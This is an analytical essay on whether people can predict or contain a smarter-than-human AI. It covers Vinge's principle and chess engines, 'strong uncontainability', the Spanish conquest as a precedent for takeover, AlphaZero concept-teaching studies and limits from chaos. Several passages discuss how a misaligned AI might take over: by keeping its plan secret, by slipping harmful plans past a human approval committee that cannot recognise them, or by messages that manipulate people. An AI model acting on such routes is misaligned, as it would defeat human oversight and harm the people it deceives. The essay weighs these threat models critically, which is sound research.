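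Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the rule outside fiction. In a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The usual example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If you could predict every move it would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all its moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the same reasoning for superintelligence as a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and would then be as smart as a system that is by definition smarter than any person.

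The principle still allows a weaker player to predict many of a stronger player's moves. For example, a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will take an undefended queen. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies how often people's moves match a computer's, makes this point in the lecture *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*. He gives much less weight to a match when one move clearly stands out than to a match when many moves are nearly equal.

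The principle also applies only to people working without a machine. One reader of Arbital objects that a person could predict every move by doing Deep Blue's calculations on paper, so Deep Blue may only be faster than people, not more intelligent. That may be a fair point about the word "intelligent", but calculating by hand would take too long to predict the next move during a game.

### Knowing the result without knowing the steps

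People can be less sure of a smarter agent's next action while being more sure of the result it will reach. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. When Deep Blue's programmers made it better at chess than they were, they could no longer predict its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. Vinge was more pessimistic in 1993, writing that authors who tried to imagine a world with superhuman minds felt "an opaque wall across the future", but Arbital's article rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

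In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident enough of arriving to get in. He would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and had to take a completely different route.

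The same essay compares the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would predict the same move from either player, the one that looks best to him. He still believes that Kasparov is better, and a game between the two would test this belief. He expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov.

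One can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps when no intelligence is involved. A commenter in *SEQ RERUN Belief in Intelligence* points out that nobody can predict a single coin toss, but about half the tosses in a long series will be heads. In the LessWrong discussion of the original essay, another reader uses a pinball machine to explain how predicting Kasparov's win is different. If you know how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at each point, you can work out where it will end up, but you can't work out who will win a chess game from how likely you think each of Kasparov's moves is unless you also know that he is trying to win.

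### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital makes this precise with an imaginary opponent, a chess program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to play each legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your probabilities.

In any position, you have exactly the same expectations about where Deep Blue and RandomBlue will move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue makes you think you will do worse than you expected, while the same move from RandomBlue makes you think you will win sooner.

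The reason is that Deep Blue selects moves for their value. Let EU[y] be Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning if it plays move y. If it plays z, then, leaving aside exact ties,

EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y.

Suppose you expected Deep Blue to play x, but it plays z, which you thought was poor. You now know that Deep Blue estimated EU[z] to be greater than EU[x]. Perhaps x was worse than you thought, but Deep Blue also chose z over every other move you preferred to it, and you are unlikely to have overrated them all. It is more likely that Deep Blue found an advantage in z that you missed. RandomBlue's choice gives you no such evidence, because it picks moves by lottery, regardless of what they are worth. Deep Blue's choice should worry you only if its estimates are usually better than yours.

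Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) contains an earlier version of this comparison, in which the random player imitated Kasparov. Some readers objected that a careful forecaster would give no chance to a dreadful move that Kasparov would never make, so the imitation would never make it either. This is true of moves that the forecaster can recognise as dreadful, but the imitation plays badly because it also makes bad moves that the forecaster can't recognise. Another reader suggested letting Kasparov supply the probabilities himself, and expected the resulting random player to be extremely strong. The difference in strength between Deep Blue and RandomBlue therefore depends on how much the observer knows about chess.

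The rules of chess settle which positions are winning, but no person or computer can trace all the consequences of those rules. One can therefore have the same beliefs about every move and different beliefs about the result, even though the moves determine the result. Yudkowsky and Soares address this apparent contradiction in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another part of the supplement to their book. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, shows how absurd it would be to assume that knowing the rules means knowing all their consequences. In its example, two chess programs agree that they know the rules, conclude that they must therefore know whether White can force a win, and decide that there is no reason to play.

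An observer with unlimited computing power could work out which moves were best. When predicting a perfect player's move, this observer would give all the probability to those moves, so picking moves at random with those probabilities would also produce perfect play. A person with limited computing power has to treat "any of these 20 moves might come next" and "the move will be a good one" as two separate pieces of knowledge.

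### A worked example

Chess is too complicated to calculate this exactly, so a made-up game is used here. Suppose a player has 20 possible moves, each with a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. You cannot see the values. A perfect player sees them all and takes the best move, while a random player picks one at random, with every move equally likely.

From your point of view, each chooser has a 5 per cent chance of picking any given move. The random chooser gets a value of 0.5 on average. The perfect chooser gets the best of the 20 values, which is below some number v only if all 20 are, and the probability of that is v²⁰. The average best value is 1 minus the area under the curve v²⁰ between 0 and 1. That area is 1/21, so the perfect chooser gets 20/21 on average, or about 0.95.

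The choice also gives you information about the moves. Before a perfect chooser acts, you expect each of the 20 moves to be worth 0.5. Afterwards you expect the chosen move to be worth about 0.95 and each of the others about 0.48. If the random chooser picks the same move instead, your estimates all stay at 0.5.

With a different number of moves, n, the perfect chooser expects n/(n + 1):

| Possible moves | Your chance of guessing the perfect chooser's move | Random chooser expects | Perfect chooser expects |
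|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |

As the number of moves grows, the perfect chooser's move gets harder to guess, but you can be more confident that its result will be good. If you knew enough to narrow 20 moves down to the best five, picking one of those five at random would give an average result of about 0.86, much closer to the perfect chooser's 0.95 than a random pick from all 20.

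In the made-up game, we assume that the perfect chooser wants a high value, can see the values, has many moves to choose from, and starts in a position where some of those moves are likely to be good. A forecast that a smarter agent will win in real life depends on similar assumptions being true.

### What the forecast depends on

Predicting the outcome depends on knowing the goal. Yudkowsky can predict that he will reach the airport only because he knows that the friend who is driving him wants to take him there. In chess, the goal is part of the rules. Nobody knows what a misaligned AI's final goal would be, so nobody can predict, for instance, that it would fill the world with computers calculating pi.

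Arbital points out that people can sometimes recognise good design without knowing what it is for. If we found a well-designed alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, even if we didn't know what the machine was for. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom similarly predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would follow economic logic in some respects.

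One can therefore predict that a conquering AI would gain control of whatever it needed. This prediction relies on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's doubts about whether trained AIs would want power that badly apply here too. An AI might be a brilliant strategist and never try to take over, just as Kasparov could lose to a child if he wanted the child to win.

AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to AI risk, compares a superintelligence to Magnus Carlsen, the chess player with the highest rating any human has reached. You can't predict which moves Carlsen will use to beat you, but you can say that he is better than you at finding winning moves. The site also says that people could defeat all the world's chimpanzees, even if the chimpanzees united and were as numerous as we are.

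Carlsen's advantage at chess would not help him much in a boxing match. Deep Blue was superhuman only at chess, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses it as a prime example of narrow AI. The relevant skills in a struggle for power would include persuasion, hacking, engineering and organisation. AISafety.info defines intelligence as any traits that go into making effective decisions, which covers most of these skills, but people would have to find out whether a particular AI has them.

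The advantage also has to be large for the win to be predictable. Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov illustrates unpredictable moves well, but it is a poor example of a predictable win because Deep Blue won by only 3.5 points to 2.5, as Regan records in another lecture, *Chess and Informatics*, and had lost their match the year before.

Stockfish, one of the strongest modern chess programs, is a better example. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives its rating as about 3700 and the human record, set by Carlsen, as 2882. Under the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, a player rated D points below an opponent expects to score

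1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 818 points, Carlsen at his best could expect about one point in 112 games, probably from two draws.

Even Stockfish is worse than people at judging some chess positions. In a "fortress", one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. Beginners can see that some fortresses are draws, but Stockfish rates the side with more pieces as winning. These positions are rare, so Stockfish still beats everyone. An AI could likewise be worse than people at some tasks and still win, provided people couldn't steer the contest towards those tasks.

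Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the right strategy. Being cleverer doesn't help because there is no better strategy left to discover. AISafety.info accepts that the Carlsen comparison matters only if there is a large and complex space of strategies to search.

A domain is rich if people cannot list and check all the options, or do not know enough about how it works to say what is impossible. *What is Vinge's principle?*, another answer from AISafety.info, gives geopolitics as an example of not knowing what is impossible. It suggests that any domain where people keep discovering better strategies must be rich. War, business and computer security clearly qualify. Some of the best moves might rely on facts that people do not yet know. But an AI in a rich domain could still have very few options, or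 none if its only computer has no power.

One can predict that the stronger player will win only if its starting position is not already lost. The friend driving Yudkowsky to an airport an hour away cannot get him there for a flight that leaves in five minutes, however well the friend knows the roads. In the made-up game, if a player's position were so bad that no move could be worth more than 0.1, the perfect chooser would expect only about 0.095. Chess players can study the effect of a worse starting position by giving the stronger side fewer pieces.

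This is the hardest condition to check for an AI. A new AI might start with no factories, soldiers or legal rights, while people have all three. It might also start inside the computers that run those factories and armies.

### Whether the world is enough like chess

Chess has fixed rules and gives both players equal forces, and anyone who predicted Kasparov's defeat had decades of results to go on. Regan's history of computer chess starts with work by Alan Turing and others in the 1950s. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet $1,000 that no computer would defeat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by 4.5 points to 1.5, but the program he played became the first to win a game against a master. A program earned a master's rating in 1981, and others were defeating grandmasters by 1988.

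Unlike a chess game, a contest between AI and humanity would have no fixed rules or equal forces. Stockfish's rating of 3700 is calculated from a great many games, but no contest between AI and humanity has ever taken place, so the claim that an AI would be as superior to people in a struggle for the world as Stockfish is at chess is a judgement. A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open.

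The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman add two more differences in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that some AI will far outperform today's people in many fields. But in a real conflict, people could use AI too. An AI with long-term plans would then have to beat people helped by AI engineers, programmers and advisers that have no long-term plans of their own.

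Barak and Edelman also argue that the real world is too chaotic for very long-range strategy to help much. Advanced methods improve a weather forecast for the next few days, but no amount of skill helps much beyond a certain point. They see a similar pattern in Swedish army test scores. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If the ability to process information were the key to long-term leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent.

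The Swedish figures are weak evidence about superintelligence because they compare people of fairly similar ability. A capable AI might also have whatever else makes executives successful.

The argument about chaos is better, but chaos doesn't make skill useless. If half the value of each move in the made-up game came from luck, the perfect chooser would still average 0.73 per move, against 0.5 for the random chooser. Over 40 such moves, much of the luck would cancel out, and the expected score would be about 29 to 20. Luck would matter more in a takeover that depended on one irreversible gamble. An AI also doesn't have to foresee everything, because it can change its plan, just as the friend driving to the airport can take another road if the first one is blocked.

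Chess gives mixed evidence on whether human helpers would make a difference. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But there seem to have been no major tournaments of this kind since AlphaZero, a much stronger chess AI, arrived in 2017, presumably because the people would no longer add anything. People with AI helpers might still do well if the helpers were nearly as capable as the attacker and really on their side. Kokotajlo and Buterin's disagreement about *AI 2027* was largely about whether AI helpers would meet both conditions.

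Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the comparison with chess holds for any AI that predicts and steers the real world. As such an AI gets smarter, they argue, it becomes harder to say what it will do but easier to say that it will get what it wants. *The Problem*, a statement by their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the real world's lack of fixed rules strengthens this point. Real life offers far more options than chess, so people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss the one that mattered. The statement also quotes Stuart Russell, who calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people.

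This is a good answer to the point about rules. In the table above, extra moves help the perfect chooser but not the random one. But people would have more options as well. They might be able to cut off an AI's electricity, for example, which a chess player cannot do to Stockfish during a game. Extra options favour whichever side is better at finding and testing the good ones, and testing in the real world takes time. MIRI accepts this, and makes the comparison that a car 100 times faster would not make a trip to the shops 100 times shorter.

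MIRI needs a different argument to answer the point about equal forces. It suggests thinking of a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, which comes to about 200 years of thought every week. MIRI expects such an AI to develop much better technology and to avoid open conflict until it could win. If that is right, the AI's starting position would hardly matter, because it would have improved its position before anyone knew there was a contest. But this is a claim about how quickly an AI could turn thought into power, and Stockfish's record is no evidence for it, because Stockfish never has to build its own pieces.

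MIRI can't cite a record of earlier contests either. It points out that AI has overtaken people at one task after another, often soon after it could first do the task. That is a reason to expect AI to become better at many of the skills a takeover would require, but it is weaker evidence of how those skills would combine against opponents who already control almost everything.

Chess shows that a person can have good reason to expect defeat without being able to name the winning moves. Our inability to say how an AI would beat us is therefore a poor reason to think it would lose. But people know that Stockfish will win because they have seen how strong it is. If an AI already had a decisive strategic advantage, it would win by definition, and nobody would need a comparison with chess to predict that. Chess can't show whether an AI could gain that advantage.

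## Methods that people would not recognise even if shown them

A person who loses to Stockfish can replay the game and usually see where they went wrong. But some writers expect that people would not understand a superintelligence's plans even if they read them in advance. This is a stronger claim than that nobody could predict what it would do next, and it needs its own evidence.

Arbital calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use there. Even a fairly weak program can surprise people in this way if it searches among options they find hard to think about. Many anecdotes about algorithms doing odd things may be examples of this.

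People can fail to foresee a plan in three ways. The table applies them to somebody trying to cool a house in the tenth century:

| Grade | Why people miss the plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | Nobody happened to think of it, though somebody could have | Running a stream through the living room |
| Uninventable | They lack the skill or time to find it, but would see its merit once shown | A tower that catches the wind, for a villager who has never seen one |
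| Unrecognisable | They lack facts without which the plan looks useless | An air conditioner |

*Strong uncontainability* is the ability to win by methods people would not recognise. Yudkowsky's usual example is the air conditioner, which the LessWrong article *strong uncontainability* explains in some detail. Somebody in the tenth century would understand the problem of a hot house and might suggest using the stream or building somewhere cooler. Now suppose a visitor hands them the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, showing a sealed loop of pipe that runs partly indoors and partly outdoors, with a pump and a narrow valve. The pump squeezes the gas in the pipe, which makes it hot, and the gas gives up this heat outdoors. Past the valve the pressure drops, so the contents become much colder than the room and absorb heat from it.

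A reader who doesn't know that pressure affects temperature has no reason to think this would cool anything. They also don't know about electricity, so they can't see what would drive the pump, and they would sensibly choose the stream.

The reader isn't stupid, and a patient explanation of the missing facts might be enough to convince them. Switching the machine on would also convince them. People might therefore still come to understand a plan they didn't recognise at first. The LessWrong article leaves open whether a superintelligence would also have powers that nobody could explain to people even afterwards, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

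A committee that had to approve everything an AI did could block a harmful plan that none of its members could have invented, as long as they saw the harm when they read it. But it might approve a plan whose harm they could not recognise, because the dangerous step would look pointless.

### Reasons to expect such methods, and reasons to doubt them

Unrecognisable plans are most likely in domains that people know little about. The LessWrong article's main example is human psychology, which is complicated and works in many ways that are still unknown. People who discovered new ways to exploit it have often been surprised. Someone who had never seen an optical illusion would not expect small arrowheads to make two equal lines look unequal. An AI that understood the mind much better than we do might find a series of messages that would change a person's decision but look ordinary to anyone else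 who read them.

People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth, but they could not have recognised most of the twentieth century's best solutions to their problems. The present generation is very unlikely to be the first to know all the facts that matter.

This is good evidence that important facts remain undiscovered, but weaker evidence that an AI could soon discover and use them. About 900 years passed between the tenth century and the first modern air conditioner, and people spent much of that time doing experiments as well as thinking. A new AI would start with roughly the facts its makers had. MIRI estimates that a superintelligence could do 200 years of thinking in a week, but that estimate does not include laboratory work.

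People understand some domains very well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemical reactions precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. But an agent could still surprise them in many other ways, because even chemists who know all the relevant rules can't predict everything an unfamiliar molecule would do inside a human body.

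The LessWrong article treats the Fermi paradox as weak evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow travel faster than light. The paradox is that people have seen no sign of aliens, although the universe has had billions of years to produce them. If faster-than-light travel were possible, aliens could have reached the Earth from much farther away, and their absence would be even harder to explain. This evidence concerns only very great powers, such as faster-than-light travel, and an AI could defeat people without leaving the Earth.

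No agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain, because nobody can do anything surprising in an honest game of tic-tac-toe. Whether an AI can be contained therefore depends heavily on which domains it can reach. The article gives 20 per cent and 80 per cent as possible levels of reasonable confidence in containing an AI on an isolated computer with very limited ways to communicate, but does not choose between them.

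### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence would use strange technology that people did not know was possible. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes them as writing, "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns." In the same chapter, according to Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they imagine an ancient blacksmith learning to build a refrigerator. The blacksmith could follow every instruction correctly without knowing what the machine was for.

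Years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo drew almost the opposite lesson from the same history in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He argues that a small force can conquer a large region with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. On this view, an AI might take over without any technology that people would find strange.

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés got into the city by asking for an audience with the emperor, then took him hostage and tried to rule through him. In 1520 the city rebelled, and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. By the final assault in May 1521 they had about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Aztecs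 had between 80,000 and 300,000.

Guns played a smaller part in the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs than the comparison suggests. Kokotajlo points out in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that the Spaniards mostly fought with swords and that their guns took two minutes to reload. Many of them swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. An Aztec who saw only a drawing of a gun could not have known what it did, so until the first shot the gun was a little like the air conditioner. After that, the defenders could learn from experience, and they drove an army with guns out of their capital.

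Kokotajlo thinks the defenders were also at a disadvantage because the Spaniards had more experience of conquest and of meeting unfamiliar peoples. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 soldiers, invited the Inca emperor to a meeting and seized him, much as Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk calls this a weak form of cognitive uncontainability, because the Incas did not expect the kidnapping. Another replies that the Incas understood deception and would easily have seen how the ambush could work if a spy had warned them about it. They overlooked the plan, or perhaps they considered it and thought the Spaniards would not dare.

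It is hard to know exactly what the defenders believed. *Polygamy, Human Sacrifices, and Steel* (Lakeman, 2020) reviews a history by Townsend that relies heavily on accounts in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' own language. Aztec writers wrote them 20 to 50 years after the conquest, when everybody knew how it had ended. Even so, historians now mostly reject the old story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods.

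Kokotajlo estimates that local allies made up about 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Aztec rule made such allies easier to find. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Aztecs collected tribute from subject provinces without the expense of occupying them. This presumably left many cities with leaders and warriors who could change sides. Tlaxcalans were already considering rebellion when the Spaniards took shelter in their city.

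The Tlaxcalans must have recognised the plan to overthrow the Aztecs, since they joined it. But they did not foresee, or could not prevent, the Spaniards later breaking their treaties and dominating the whole region. This part of the story most resembles a plausible AI takeover. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

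Smallpox killed many people during Cortés's war. Readers including Matthew Barnett, who expects AIs to prefer negotiation, told Kokotajlo that he had underestimated disease. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may happen only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books. His best supporting case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. But capturing ports is much easier than ruling an empire, so Afonso's success does not show that Cortés would have won without smallpox. An epidemic also kills commanders and interrupts harvests, so counting deaths can understate how much it weakens a state.

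Smallpox is not an example of strong uncontainability, which requires the winner to know and use a fact that the loser lacks. Of everything that happened, the disease was what the defenders had the least chance of understanding, but nobody in 1520 knew what caused it, and the epidemic was not part of Cortés's plan. An AI that designed a disease, as Sable does, would know how it worked. People today would also recognise the general plan, though perhaps not the particular molecule.

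The conquest is therefore good evidence that people can lose to plans they overlook, but poor evidence that they can lose to plans they would not recognise even if shown them. But recognising a plan may not be enough to stop it. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* points out that even with centuries of hindsight, it is very hard to say what the Aztecs should have done. Killing Cortés at once might only have gained them time and brought a worse attack later.

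### Whether people can understand superhuman chess

Some people take comfort from how chess engines win. Early engines gave the pieces much the same values as human players did, and they found no secret opening that wins by force. They beat people by calculating accurately, and they played an absurd-looking move if the calculation favoured it. By analogy, a conquering AI might use theft, bribery and persuasion, which everybody understands, but make fewer mistakes than human criminals.

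One reply is that those engines played ugly moves because they judged positions crudely, though they calculated very well. Strong players admire the games of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Another reply is that an ugly plan can be unrecognisable too. An expert may understand exactly what a winning move does and still dismiss it as a blunder. In one six-piece ending, the winning side needs up to 262 moves to force checkmate, and strong players cannot see what many of these moves achieve. They know the moves work only because computers have calculated every possibility.

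*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which do more to produce its strong play. However, a network that represents a position in an unfamiliar way can still choose a move whose purpose people understand.

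The most direct test is whether people can learn what the machine knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human chess and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They did it in four steps:

1. They found positions where AlphaZero clearly preferred one continuation to others it had considered.
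2. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger along the preferred continuation.
3. They kept only patterns that another AI could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games.
4. They collected positions that illustrated each remaining pattern and gave them to the grandmasters as puzzles.

The mathematics of the second step is fairly simple. Let z⁺ₜ be the list of internal numbers after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the list after t moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v that made

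|v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, with v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The inequality requires the weighted total to be at least as high along the better continuation as along the worse one. Keeping the weights small leaves most of them at zero, so the pattern involves only a few of the network's numbers. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

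In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece on that side and keep attacking. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This reduces the immediate pressure and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve some puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally tried a new set. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the scores, with 36 to 48 puzzles per player over the three phases:

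| Player | Correct before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 2 | 33% | 58% |
| Grandmaster 3 | 25% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are consistent with three of the players getting 12 puzzles per test and the other getting 16. If so, the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player got one more puzzle right. Some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle, or from an easier final set. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

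The players' comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against the usual human principles. This suggests that even the best players can recognise some superhuman moves that they would rarely find themselves. The players still missed more than half of the final puzzles, so recognising a plan in one position did not mean they could reliably produce a similar one in another.

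In the third step, the researchers kept only ideas that another AI could learn, which excluded the ones most likely to baffle people. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, but it cannot show how much.

Chess is also a poor source of examples like the air conditioner, because both players know all the rules and a grandmaster never loses to an undiscovered one. If moves can be hard to recognise even in chess, plans that depend on unknown facts about chemistry or the mind could be harder still.

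### Proofs that people can check before they understand them

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it for generations. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

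Alpöge published the proof as a Lean file of about 17 million lines instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages.

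The checking took about a day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed the week before:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers and announced "full confidence" in the result. These checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to extract the proof's ideas.

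Much of the difficulty comes from the proof's length. A person who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to finish it. The proof uses familiar material. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio describes it as drawing on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. It may contain ideas that people will find natural once somebody explains them.

The proof shows that recognising a success is different from understanding it. Strong uncontainability concerns recognition, meaning whether people shown a method would believe that it works. Mathematicians knew the next day that the 17 million lines were correct because they had Lean, but nobody could have known this by looking at them without a computer. Whether people can recognise a method therefore depends on their tools as well as their knowledge.

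A similar checker for an AI's plans would be useful, but proofs are unusually easy to check. Lean's mathematical library already contained a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis, whereas nobody has a precise statement of "this plan leaves people in control of their future", or a complete set of rules for how people, markets and armies behave. A checker might settle narrower questions, such as whether a program can send data over a particular connection, but an AI that passed that check could still persuade someone to send the data for it.

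### Which grade each case supports

| Case | Grade it supports | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner in the tenth century | Unrecognisable | The gap in knowledge took about 900 years to build up |
| Conquest of Mexico | Overlooked | Disease and local allies did much of the work |
| AlphaZero's concepts | Uninventable, or nearly so | Four players, and only concepts chosen for being teachable |
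| Longest chess endings | Unrecognisable without a computer | Very few pieces and fixed rules |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Uninventable in practice, but recognisable with a checker | People may understand it in time |

The clearest example of an unrecognisable method is still the air conditioner, which depends on centuries of discoveries that only one side had. An AI would need a comparable lead in knowledge in at least one domain that mattered. Human psychology is probably the most worrying candidate, because people know little about it and an AI can experiment on it just by talking to them.

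A conquering AI might not need such a lead. If it can keep its plan secret, it gains little if the plan is also unrecognisable. Cortés won with plans that his allies understood. The claim that nobody can name the method in advance is true even if the method is one that people overlooked. Strong uncontainability would matter most to people who hoped to stay safe by reading an AI's plans before approving them.

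## What limits even a far more capable AI

An AI with a plan that nobody recognised would still have to carry it out in the physical world. It would need electricity and working machines, and people control nearly all of both. Some things are also impossible for any mind to predict, however clever, and in some cases we can calculate how soon prediction fails.

### Chaos

A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in how it starts grow so fast that nobody can predict it far ahead. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated how quickly these differences grow on a simplified pinball table.

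Three round disks stand in a triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two of them is 5 centimetres. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. There is no friction, and the ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrived. Now imagine launching the ball twice, along parallel paths a tiny distance d apart:

1. The disk is curved, so the two paths meet it where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The directions differ by an angle of at least d/R.
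2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. The ball has to travel at least a distance L to reach the next disk. By then the paths are at least 2L/R × d apart, which is 5d.

Each further bounce multiplies the gap by at least five, so after N bounces it is at least 5ᴺ × d. If the paths start one atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, they are at least 2.4 centimetres apart after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the middle of the next disk, the other misses it. Under quantum mechanics, no one can fix the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width without making its speed less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

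Better equipment helps only a little. A player who could place the ball to within a millimetre could predict its path for about two bounces. Placing it ten million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would add only about ten more.

Weather forecasting has a similar limit. Heninger and Aysja Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that, more than about ten days ahead, the best simulations do worse than looking up the usual weather for that place and time of year.

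This rules out some of the more extravagant stories about AI. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger's essay, describes one of them. An AI that can only talk to its keeper says something that makes the keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with nanofactories that can kill everyone. The AI couldn't plan this because it would have to predict many chaotic systems in a row.

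AI Impacts also suggests that chaos might make people harder to manipulate. If an AI had a perfect copy of somebody's brain, it could try thousands of messages on the copy and send the person the one that worked. But groups of neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow within a second, so the copy might soon behave differently from the person. This argument is much more speculative than the pinball calculation, because it is hard to tell chaos from ordinary noise in a whole brain. Chaos would also protect people only against very precise manipulation. Con artists manage to deceive people without a copy of anyone's brain, and an AI that writes to a million people needs to know only roughly how many will agree.

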